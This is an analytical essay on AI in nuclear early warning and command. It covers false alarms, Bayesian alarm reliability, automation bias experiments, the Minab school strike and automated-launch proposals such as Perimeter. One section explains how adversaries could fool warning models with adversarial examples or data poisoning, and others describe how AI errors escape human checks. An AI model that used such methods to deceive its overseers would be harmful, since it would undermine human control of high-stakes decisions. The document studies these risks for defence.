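A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. This message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. On 3 June Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary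 to Carter, adds that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 land-based missiles, all of them supposedly already landed.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the figures did not change as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data took another route.

Software that had learned what normal messages looked like would probably have flagged these. But a program that monitored only the sensors would have found no fault, because the sensors were working. Error-checking codes were a simpler remedy. The sender computes a short number from the contents of each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed on the way. Engineers installed an automatic check after 3 June, but it didn't stop the same error from raising another alarm on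 6 June. NORAD later added error-checking codes and gave the line check a different format from a real warning.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, blamed poor management and inadequate computers for the system's shortcomings. In 1985 the GAO reported that false events were still occurring. Defence Secretary Harold Brown had told Carter in the 1980 memorandum that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning. His worry supports the case for integration, because even false alarms that officers catch in time can reduce their trust in the system.

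### What an alarm means

If software did reduce false alarms, leaders would still need to know how far to believe the next one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

P(attack given an alarm) = (P × D) / (P × D + (1 − P) × F)

P, known as the prior, is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm. D is the chance that the system detects an attack, and F is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. If, for illustration, P is 1 in 1,000,000, D is 99.9% and F is 1 in 100,000, the system would raise a false alarm about once in 274 years. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 999, and about 10,000 false alarms. So even though the system would rarely miss an attack or raise a false alarm, only 999 of its 10,999 alarms, or about 9%, would signal an actual attack.

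The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. All its figures are illustrative, and every sensor detects 99.9% of attacks.

| Case | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
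| The original sensor in a severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% |
| Two sensors read by one model | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the figure from 9% to about 50%, but a crisis raises it to 99% even with no improvement in the equipment.

Better sensing does not supply the prior probability of an attack, which is a political judgement about what a rival's leaders want, fear and expect the other side to do. Two advisers can therefore look at the same alarm, reason correctly and disagree. An adviser who puts the risk of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000,000 before the alarm should think the alarm is probably false, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should be about 91% sure that it is real.

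Nobody, therefore, should have read the 99.9% at Thule as the probability of an attack. A computer can calculate how closely the data resemble an attack, but converting that into a probability requires a prior, and a person has to choose either the prior or the data it comes from. The same caution applies to the confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit wants its new alerts to include.

The Soviet Union did try to compute this kind of judgement. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that tracked the balance of forces to determine when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike, and the program's results then reinforced that belief.

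The historical record was much worse than the imaginary system's. In the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater studied, four incidents, or about one every 137 days, reached the "threat assessment conference", the second of three alert levels. If these conferences count as alarms and the illustrative prior of 1 in 1,000,000 is right, each had about a 1 in 7,300 chance of being a response to a real attack. Officers were right to doubt alarms at first, and the software could have been much better.

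A government also has to choose which error it would rather risk. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. Engineers could tune the same model to suit either country, but the Chinese setting would produce more false alarms.

### Two sensors, one model

Adding a second, independent sensor raises the odds that an alarm is real far more than improving the first sensor does. If a radar has the same illustrative error rates as the satellite, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days. An alarm from both then means an attack 99.99% of the time. But requiring both to agree raises the chance of missing an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%.

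Now suppose that one model interprets the data from both sensors. On one day in 1,000,000, again an illustrative figure, a bad update or a wrongly learned pattern makes it mistake harmless data from both for an attack. This shared error is 10,000 times more common than both sensors failing separately on the same day. An alarm from both now means an attack only about half the time, and the officer's screen would show two sensors in agreement either way.

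Pathfinder raises this problem on a larger scale. If 300 sensors feed one program, an error in that program can affect what officers learn from all of them.

Shared errors can also hide an attack. A filter might, for example, wrongly discard one real missile in every thousand. If its errors are independent, it will still show nearly all the missiles in an attack by 200. But if the errors occur because its training data did not include a certain type of missile, it may discard all 200 in an attack that uses that type.

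### What the training data leave out

A model can learn what a launch looks like from decades of missile tests and space launches, but it has no examples of a nuclear attack to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues say there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate that a pre-emptive nuclear attack was coming. They add that a state preparing to strike first might look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to retaliate. A model could learn to flag unusual behaviour by a rival, but leaders could not tell from that what the rival intended.

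A crisis also produces different data from peacetime, which Messmer sees as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely here. States move their forces and hold exercises, and if fighting starts they may fire conventional missiles, jam radars or attack shared sensors. A model might then make many more mistakes than its peacetime tests suggested, just when leaders would be most ready to believe it. In the table, the original sensor's alarm is 99% reliable in a severe crisis. If the same crisis raised the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to an illustrative 1 in 1,000, the alarm's reliability would fall to 50%.

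An enemy can cause errors on purpose by giving a trained model an input designed to fool it, called an adversarial example. When Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019, nobody had found a robust defence against these. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. Fooling an infrared satellite in orbit is much harder than altering a digital photograph, because the attacker has to produce the misleading signal physically and usually can't test it against the real system. But a state planning an attack chooses the day, so it can wait until it has a method that works. Error rates measured on ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to how the system would perform during an attack.

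Senators Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem in 1980. Officers had been good at recognising erroneous data, but the senators asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if someone had first fed false data into the system.

An opaque model's errors are harder to catch in the time available. Officers in 1980 could see that the numbers on the screen made no sense. A neural network that misread a cloud might give a plausible position, speed and missile type, with nothing to show where it had gone wrong. Saltini describes image-recognition models that detect objects that aren't there, and argues that making a large model easier to interpret reduces its performance. She is mainly concerned with deep learning and large language models. For a narrow task with a few well-understood measurements, such as speed and altitude, a simpler model might do almost as well and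 let an engineer check how it reached its result.

### How designers could respond

Simulation can provide the examples of attacks missing from the training data. Designers can simulate thousands of attacks with different missiles, routes, weather and jamming, and include sunlight, moonrises and falling debris. This would prepare a model for every kind of false alarm that engineers already know about. But each simulation contains its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack, and the enemy has good reason to attack differently.

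Engineers could learn a lot about a new model's everyday performance by running it beside the existing system for years, without letting it influence that system, and comparing the two. But even decades of this testing would be too short to confirm a very low error rate. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 1,000,000, engineers would need about 3 million days without one, or more than 8,000 years. They could simulate that many days much faster, but the result would hold only for the conditions they simulated.

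Using diverse systems reduces the risk of a shared error. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should extend its rule about two kinds of sensor to software, by using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. NORAD did something similar in June 1980, when it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. But two models would not be fully independent if both were trained on the same small set of recorded launches or on simulations built from the same intelligence. Officers would also have to decide what to do when the two models gave different results.

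Keeping the tasks narrow is the most practical of these replies. Saltini concludes that AI is most useful in nuclear operations where its function is narrow and the design includes backups and human oversight. According to Mishra and Reiner, planners have long preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. A model that flagged a doubtful track would fit that preference better than one that deleted it, because officers would still see the original data if the model was wrong. Similarly, a program that monitored equipment could be allowed to prompt a check but not to cancel an alarm.

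Designers would also have to choose the words on the screen carefully. The Soviet system showed Petrov "launch", and Horowitz and colleagues point out that "flash" would have been closer to what the satellite had measured. Depp and Scharre make the same distinction between "fueling" and "preparing to launch". A more literal description gives an operator less reason to defer to the machine and more reason to look for other evidence, but interpreting it uses some of the time the software was supposed to save.

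## Does a human in the loop keep humans in control?

An officer can reject a warning only if they have some reason to doubt it and enough time to act on that doubt. People can therefore be in the loop at every stage of a command system and still end up following its software's suggestions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), being in the loop has historically meant verifying the command system's information and handling technical problems, as well as making the launch decision. Governments now use the phrase mainly to promise that a human will make the final decision.

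Most people in the American launch sequence check only that an order is authentic, not whether an attack is real. The warning teams examine the sensor data, and the president hears their summary. If software misled the warning teams, the mistake could still lead to a launch even if everyone after them did their job correctly.

### How a leader can lose control but keep authority

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the most familiar way a human in the loop can lose control. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. An officer might report high confidence in an attack because the software labelled a sunlit cloud as a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer might ignore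 an odd radar return because the software had not marked it.

Software can also narrow the options before the leader sees them. Suppose a planning tool is designed to find responses that destroy the most enemy launchers while killing the fewest civilians. It compares forty plans and displays the best three. Neither waiting for radar data nor telephoning Moscow would destroy any launchers, so neither appears on the screen. The president could still do either, but would have to think of it unprompted, minutes before the warheads were due.

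Human planners also shape the president's choices, since the STRATCOM commander brings prepared plans and a recommendation. But the president can ask the commander why a plan is missing and expect a reason. If a trained model left the plan out, the commander may only be able to say that the model ranked it low. The Arms Control Association warns that in a crisis, decision-makers could find themselves "more trapped by AI advice than empowered."

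The war in Iran is an example of framing in conventional warfare. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks the military is using AI targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes would win the war, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

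Even a sceptical leader may not have time to question what the software produced. Blair's timeline gives the president about seven minutes. Suppose the briefing rested on four AI-assisted judgements, and tracing the source of each took two minutes (both figures are invented). Checking all four would take eight minutes, so the president would have to take at least one on trust.

Some outputs would be hard to check even with more time. Engineers can save a model's inputs and run it again to see whether the same data produce the same answer, but that does not show whether the answer was right. For nuclear attacks, as Lin noted, there is no record to check the answer against.

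### False confidence

Shanahan thinks the emerging agreement on human control of launches deals with the easier problem. The danger of letting AI launch nuclear weapons is well understood, and a state can forbid the practice fairly simply. He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decision, even if it has no part in the launch order.

His argument starts from the number of systems that supply that information. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them or could do so. He thinks AI is almost certain to enter these neighbouring systems, whatever governments decide about the command system itself. Errors could then pass from one system to the next and grow on the way. An enemy could plant some of them, for example with faked recordings of political leaders.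 The people who finally read the information may not know that AI was involved in producing it.

In an invented example, an image-recognition model labels six lorries as missile launchers with 80% confidence. A language model that summarises the day's reports writes that launchers are leaving their base, but leaves out the 80% figure. A second office, using the same labelled images, reports the same movement. The president then hears that two sources confirm it. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and a human has read every report, but both sources rely on the same model's uncertain labels.

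Shanahan adds that there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped a recommendation, and that no current simulation can capture the whole NC3 system under such pressure. He therefore wants military and intelligence leaders to study beforehand where AI could affect nuclear decisions and have teams attack the systems to find weaknesses. He would also require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

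He presents all this as a risk to investigate, without cases or error rates, and concedes that some of the effects may differ little from those of older technology. Human analysts can also drop a caveat, but AI makes it easier for one error to appear in many reports that look independent. This is the problem of two sensors and one model again, now in the leader's briefing. Disclosure would help most if it named the model and the data. Readers would soon stop noticing a note on every page saying that AI had assisted.

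### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how far people rely on AI advice in a military task. The study recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.

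Participants gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

People with the least background in AI, measured by their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

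These figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The curve alone therefore cannot show which group used AI best. Horowitz and Kahn provide some separate evidence from participants who had done badly during practice. At the lowest level of AI background, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements, compared with nearly 70% at the highest.

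Kahn and her colleagues measured error more directly in May 2025, when they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and civilians in 9.0%.

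Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for skill, AI background and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human.

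Military training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They also got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, though the adjusted estimates account for this difference. The cadets were students identifying aircraft, so the result may not apply to experienced officers during a nuclear alert.

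The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. But the number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figures seem to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

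Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, which probably reduced automation bias. An officer at a warning screen who saw the machine's classification first would have no earlier judgement to defend. The experiments also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could reconsider only after receiving advice.

### Better machines, weaker checks

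Suppose a machine makes one error in every 100,000 cases, or ten in a million. An operator who catches 90% of those ten errors misses one, while an operator who catches 20% misses eight. The next table adds two better machines, also with invented figures.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors the operator catches | Errors left per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 8 |
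| 1 in 500,000 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.8 |

If the operator's catch rate fell from 90% to 20% after an upgrade, more errors would go uncaught than before, even if the new machine made only one-fifth as many. It would have to make one-eighth as many just to keep the number of uncaught errors the same.

A drop like that is plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice about 92% of the time, much like the careful operator in the table, but about half the advice they received was wrong. American warning officers held seven conferences a day in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, a machine that erred once in 100,000 cases would err about once in 39 years.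 An officer could serve a whole career without seeing a mistake, and would have good reason to stop checking for them.

The table leaves out the operator's own errors. Someone who wrongly overruled one correct output in 10,000 would add about 100 errors per million cases, far more than the machine made. In nuclear warning, nearly all correct outputs would indicate that nothing was happening, so the harm from overruling one would depend on what the operator could do next. An operator who could only ask for another look would cause extra work, but one who could start an alert alone would be more dangerous than the machine.

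### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. One of the accidents involved a British Tornado aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off a chain of human and machine failures, and the established practice of defaulting towards the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

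So gullible operators only partly explain the Patriot case. If an organisation teaches its crews to leave the automated setting on, a crew member who trusts it is following the organisation's practice. Kahn and colleagues similarly fault senior people for instructing staff, through written procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training officers to be sceptical would do little good if the rules required them to defer to the machine.

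### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. It is now a prominent case in debates about military AI, but much of the public evidence about AI's role in it is second-hand.

The Pentagon's report on the Minab school strike would be the best source. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials had nearly finished it months before October 2026 but planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Most of the detailed accounts retell a single Bloomberg News investigation, so newspapers that agree about Minab may be repeating the same interviews. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian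 School* says Bloomberg's sources were more than two dozen current and former officials, all of them anonymous.

The best-supported cause is an out-of-date record. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed a wall and separate entrances by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database.

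The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners choose targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

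Accounts differ on what the AI did before that final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as saying that Maven recommended the site, while NDTV says the site was on the target list because of its old classification. Both could be true. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

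Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also draws on Bloomberg, quotes officials who believe some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that someone or something had checked the intelligence.

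AI did not create the old record, and planners working from a printed copy of the same database could have chosen the same building. But speed made it less likely that someone would notice that it was out of date. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though teams can work in parallel. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for a huge opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff.

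Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, a 20-person unit using Maven matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. But a larger staff might have included someone who asked when anyone had last checked a site.

Minab therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a human with final authority over a strike can still approve a serious mistake if the only available information comes from the system that made it. The case does not show how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong, or whether it goes wrong more often than older methods. Nuclear planners prepare most targets over years, so they have far more time to check them. Minab is most comparable to nuclear planning when software revises target lists or drafts new options during a crisis.

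### Mistakes people make without AI

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing its passengers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own wrong judgement.

The Vincennes disaster is the strongest kind of evidence for integration, because the human check caused it. People under pressure panic or see what they expect to see. They also get tired, and a nuclear alarm can come at any hour. A person who has drilled the same procedure hundreds of times may follow it even when the situation calls for something else. Petrov's doubts in 1983 are reassuring, but another officer might not have shared them.

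Such people would not judge better without software. They would have more data than they could read and would have to rely on summaries by other tired people. Despite his warnings, Shanahan accepts that humans will always be highly fallible and expects AI to match or exceed them at more and more national security tasks. He still wants humans to make the launch decision, because he thinks machines cannot replicate human common sense, moral judgement and understanding of context.

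Human fallibility is a good argument for giving officers a second opinion, but a weaker one for giving them a first opinion that they will adopt as their own. A check works best when the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes. On the Vincennes, the machine was right and the crew was wrong, while at Minab the useful information was in a human analyst's note. Letting either the person or the machine halt an attack might have prevented both disasters, but it would also have stopped some justified attacks.

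### Can software prompt doubt?

Designers could try to build software that makes people check its output more. The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

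One such design would hide the machine's answer until the officer had recorded their own. Both aircraft experiments followed this order, though neither compared it with showing the machine's answer first. The design adds a few seconds and gives the officer a judgement to defend. It would not suit data that arrive too fast for anyone to read unaided, which officials most want AI to handle.

Since Minab, according to Hindustan Times, Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. No public results show how well these tools work. Ordinary code that displayed the date someone last confirmed what a building was might provide some of the same benefit.

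Such prompts help only if people can follow them up. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets rest on out-of-date records, and a tool flags nine of those ten along with 10% of the sound targets. Only one in twelve of the resulting 108 flags would point to a real problem. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 36 hours, or about a day for five analysts. In conventional targeting, that is little work to avoid nine mistaken strikes, but during a nuclear alert nobody could spend 20 minutes on even one flag.

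Prompts can also lose their effect through repetition. If eleven flags in twelve are harmless, analysts may start to dismiss them without looking, much as Defence Secretary Brown feared officers would with missile warnings. Supervisors could occasionally insert known errors to keep people alert. For nuclear warning, they would have to do this on separate training equipment to avoid another alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

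### What effective control would require

Having enough time to decide is the hardest condition to meet, because it depends on the nuclear forces as well as the software. A tool that saves two minutes gives a president more control only if the president can use them to ask questions. If planners use them to fit in more options or to launch earlier, the gain disappears. A planning tool should always list waiting as an option, with an estimate of which forces would survive the delay.

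Independent information means evidence that has not passed through the same software. Officers should be able to look at the original sensor readings, or speak to someone who has, and know which parts of a briefing came from AI. The Arms Control Association recommends that nuclear states keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and require a human to translate the output of one into the other. This would stop an error from passing directly between machines, but a human who could see only the first system's screen would just copy its errors into the second.

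The West Point results suggest that training should teach people how a system was tested and where it fails, so that their trust matches its reliability. Officers would also need regular practice with outputs that are plausible but wrong, because a reliable system will rarely produce them. Presidents and their advisers need this practice as much as warning crews do. They are likely to know less about the software, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most.

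People below the president also need the authority to refuse. A warning officer should be able to report no confidence in an alarm that the software rates highly, without having to prove the software wrong. Under a stricter rule, the officer could forward a warning only by giving a reason to believe it other than the software's score. That would reverse the Patriot practice, in which the automated setting was the default. It would also sometimes delay a true warning, a risk that a state with survivable forces can accept more easily.

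## Would automated launch or uncrewed delivery strengthen deterrence?

A rival might gamble that retaliation will never come if it knows that leaders may hesitate or that officers can refuse an order. Some strategists would therefore automate part of the launch decision, so that retaliation depends less on human resolve. The Soviet Union partly adopted this approach.

### How Perimeter works

In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes, according to an account on Daily Kos (2009). A strike that fast might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. Soviet engineers responded with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces.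 Thompson describes a chain of conditions:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors pick up signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. The system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff's war room still work.
4. If they do, and a set time passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, since officials who could order a counterattack are presumably alive. Thompson puts the wait at between 15 minutes and an hour.
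5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

If the officers in the bunker decide to launch, they fire command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, these missiles climb to about thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving land-based missiles, whose crews might be dead. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the broadcast also reaches missiles on submarines.

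Perimeter therefore has a human in the loop twice, once to switch it on and once to launch. Accounts differ on who makes the launch decision. Beudot counts three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. They would have a checklist to follow but would know little beyond some sensor readings and a dead telephone line. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

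Some descriptions of Dead Hand leave out the officers. RAND, an American research institute, lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war with Russia. It describes a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That wording does not rule out an officer in a bunker, but a reader could easily take it to mean a fully automatic launch. Ryabikhin warns that most of the published detail is rumour. The Russian defence ministry officially dates the system to 1986, and the commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Ryabikhin also repeats a claim that AI software is central to the system, but calls it unconfirmed.

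Perimeter plausibly made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the missiles turned out to be real. Sunlight that caused a false satellite warning could not have produced the ground shock and radiation that the system's sensors were meant to detect. But one event could meet both of the main conditions. An accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow would set off the sensors and might cut the line to the General Staff, and the officers would then have to guess that no war had begun.

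The United States had the parts for a similar system. According to Thompson, it deployed its own command missiles and built a worldwide network of seismic and radiation sensors, but never connected them because it feared an accident.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States should reconsider automated launch because the time available to respond to an attack is shrinking. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles that fly low, take roundabout routes and could destroy parts of the command system before anyone knew an attack had started. If an enemy believed the president could not respond in time, the threat of retaliation would lose its force.

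Lowther and McGiffin consider three ways the United States could respond to the loss of decision time without AI. It could build forces able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they would face the same shortage of time and have a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in all three and offer a fourth option, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They admit that AI is "no panacea" and say their main concern is the lost time, whichever remedy the country picks.

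*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, describes the proposal in more detail. Soon after an election, the new president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and, during a real attack, remind the president of the earlier choice that fitted best. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the closest one the president had considered and authorise the chosen response itself. A president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary. To guard against error, several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

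Manual mode is the more persuasive half of this proposal. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so they would face a launch decision without having practised it. A president who had thought through the options in peacetime, with days to ask questions, would probably decide better in a crisis. That benefit doesn't require automatic launch or, for the most part, AI.

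Automatic mode has provoked most of the objections. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the president would have made the decision in advance and the software would only carry it out. But the software would still have to decide which scenario was "closest" to the actual attack. Suppose a president had chosen one response to a large Russian attack and another to a single North Korean missile. If sensors then detected four missiles from an unidentified submarine, the software would have to treat the attack as one or the other, and the president might have wanted neither response.

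Automatic mode would also act on much weaker evidence than Perimeter. Perimeter required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a loss of contact with the leadership and an officer's decision, while automatic mode would require only the detection of incoming weapons. A false alarm would therefore trigger a launch unless the algorithms produced conflicting results, and algorithms trained on the same scarce data might all make the same mistake.

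Requiring the algorithms to agree also weakens the argument that automation is needed for speed. If they disagree, a person has to resolve the disagreement, possibly within the same six minutes considered too short for human judgment. Faster software also can't help much against a stealthy missile that no sensor has detected. Lowther and McGiffin's first option, forces that can survive a strike, would help more, and the United States already has such forces in its submarines.

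Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote in their second article, find the phrase "automated strategic response system" too vague to assess and want the debate to address specific technical benefits and risks. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams see many uses for AI in deterrence but would always keep a human in the loop for targeting and using nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite them as evidence that even optimists about the technology rarely support automated launch.

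### When does a threat deter?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up control can be useful. He imagined two mountaineers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the jump would kill both. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, the equivalent is to throw the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver.

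A simple formula expresses this logic. A challenger is thinking of crossing a line that another state has drawn. If the other state does nothing, the challenger gains G. If it carries out its threat, the challenger loses L. With p as the chance that it does so, the challenger can expect (1 − p) × G − p × L from crossing the line, and nothing from staying put. Crossing the line is a losing bet, and the threat deters, when

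p > G / (G + L)

The next table applies the formula to two cases with invented numbers. In one, a state threatens massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on its own territory. In the other, it threatens limited nuclear use if a rival seizes part of a small ally.

| Threat | G | L | p needed to deter | p if people decide | p if a machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for an attack on the homeland | 10 | 990 | 1% | 60% | 90% |
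| Nuclear use to protect a small ally | 10 | 90 | 10% | 5% | 30% |

Automation adds nothing to deterrence in the homeland case, because a far lower probability of retaliation (p) would already deter an attacker. For the same reason, the officers in Perimeter's bunker did little to weaken Soviet deterrence. If a rival thought there was one chance in three that they would refuse to launch, p might drop from 90% to 60%, which is still sixty times what deterrence requires. The same officers could also stop a mistaken launch. Automation would matter only if an attacker believed it could destroy the leadership, the command links and most of the weapons together, and so push p below 1%. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most doubt their ability to retaliate to accept the riskiest kinds of automation.

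In the ally's case, automation removes the rival's incentive to attack. If people decide, the rival can expect to gain 5 by attacking (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90). If a machine decides, the rival can expect to lose 20 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90).

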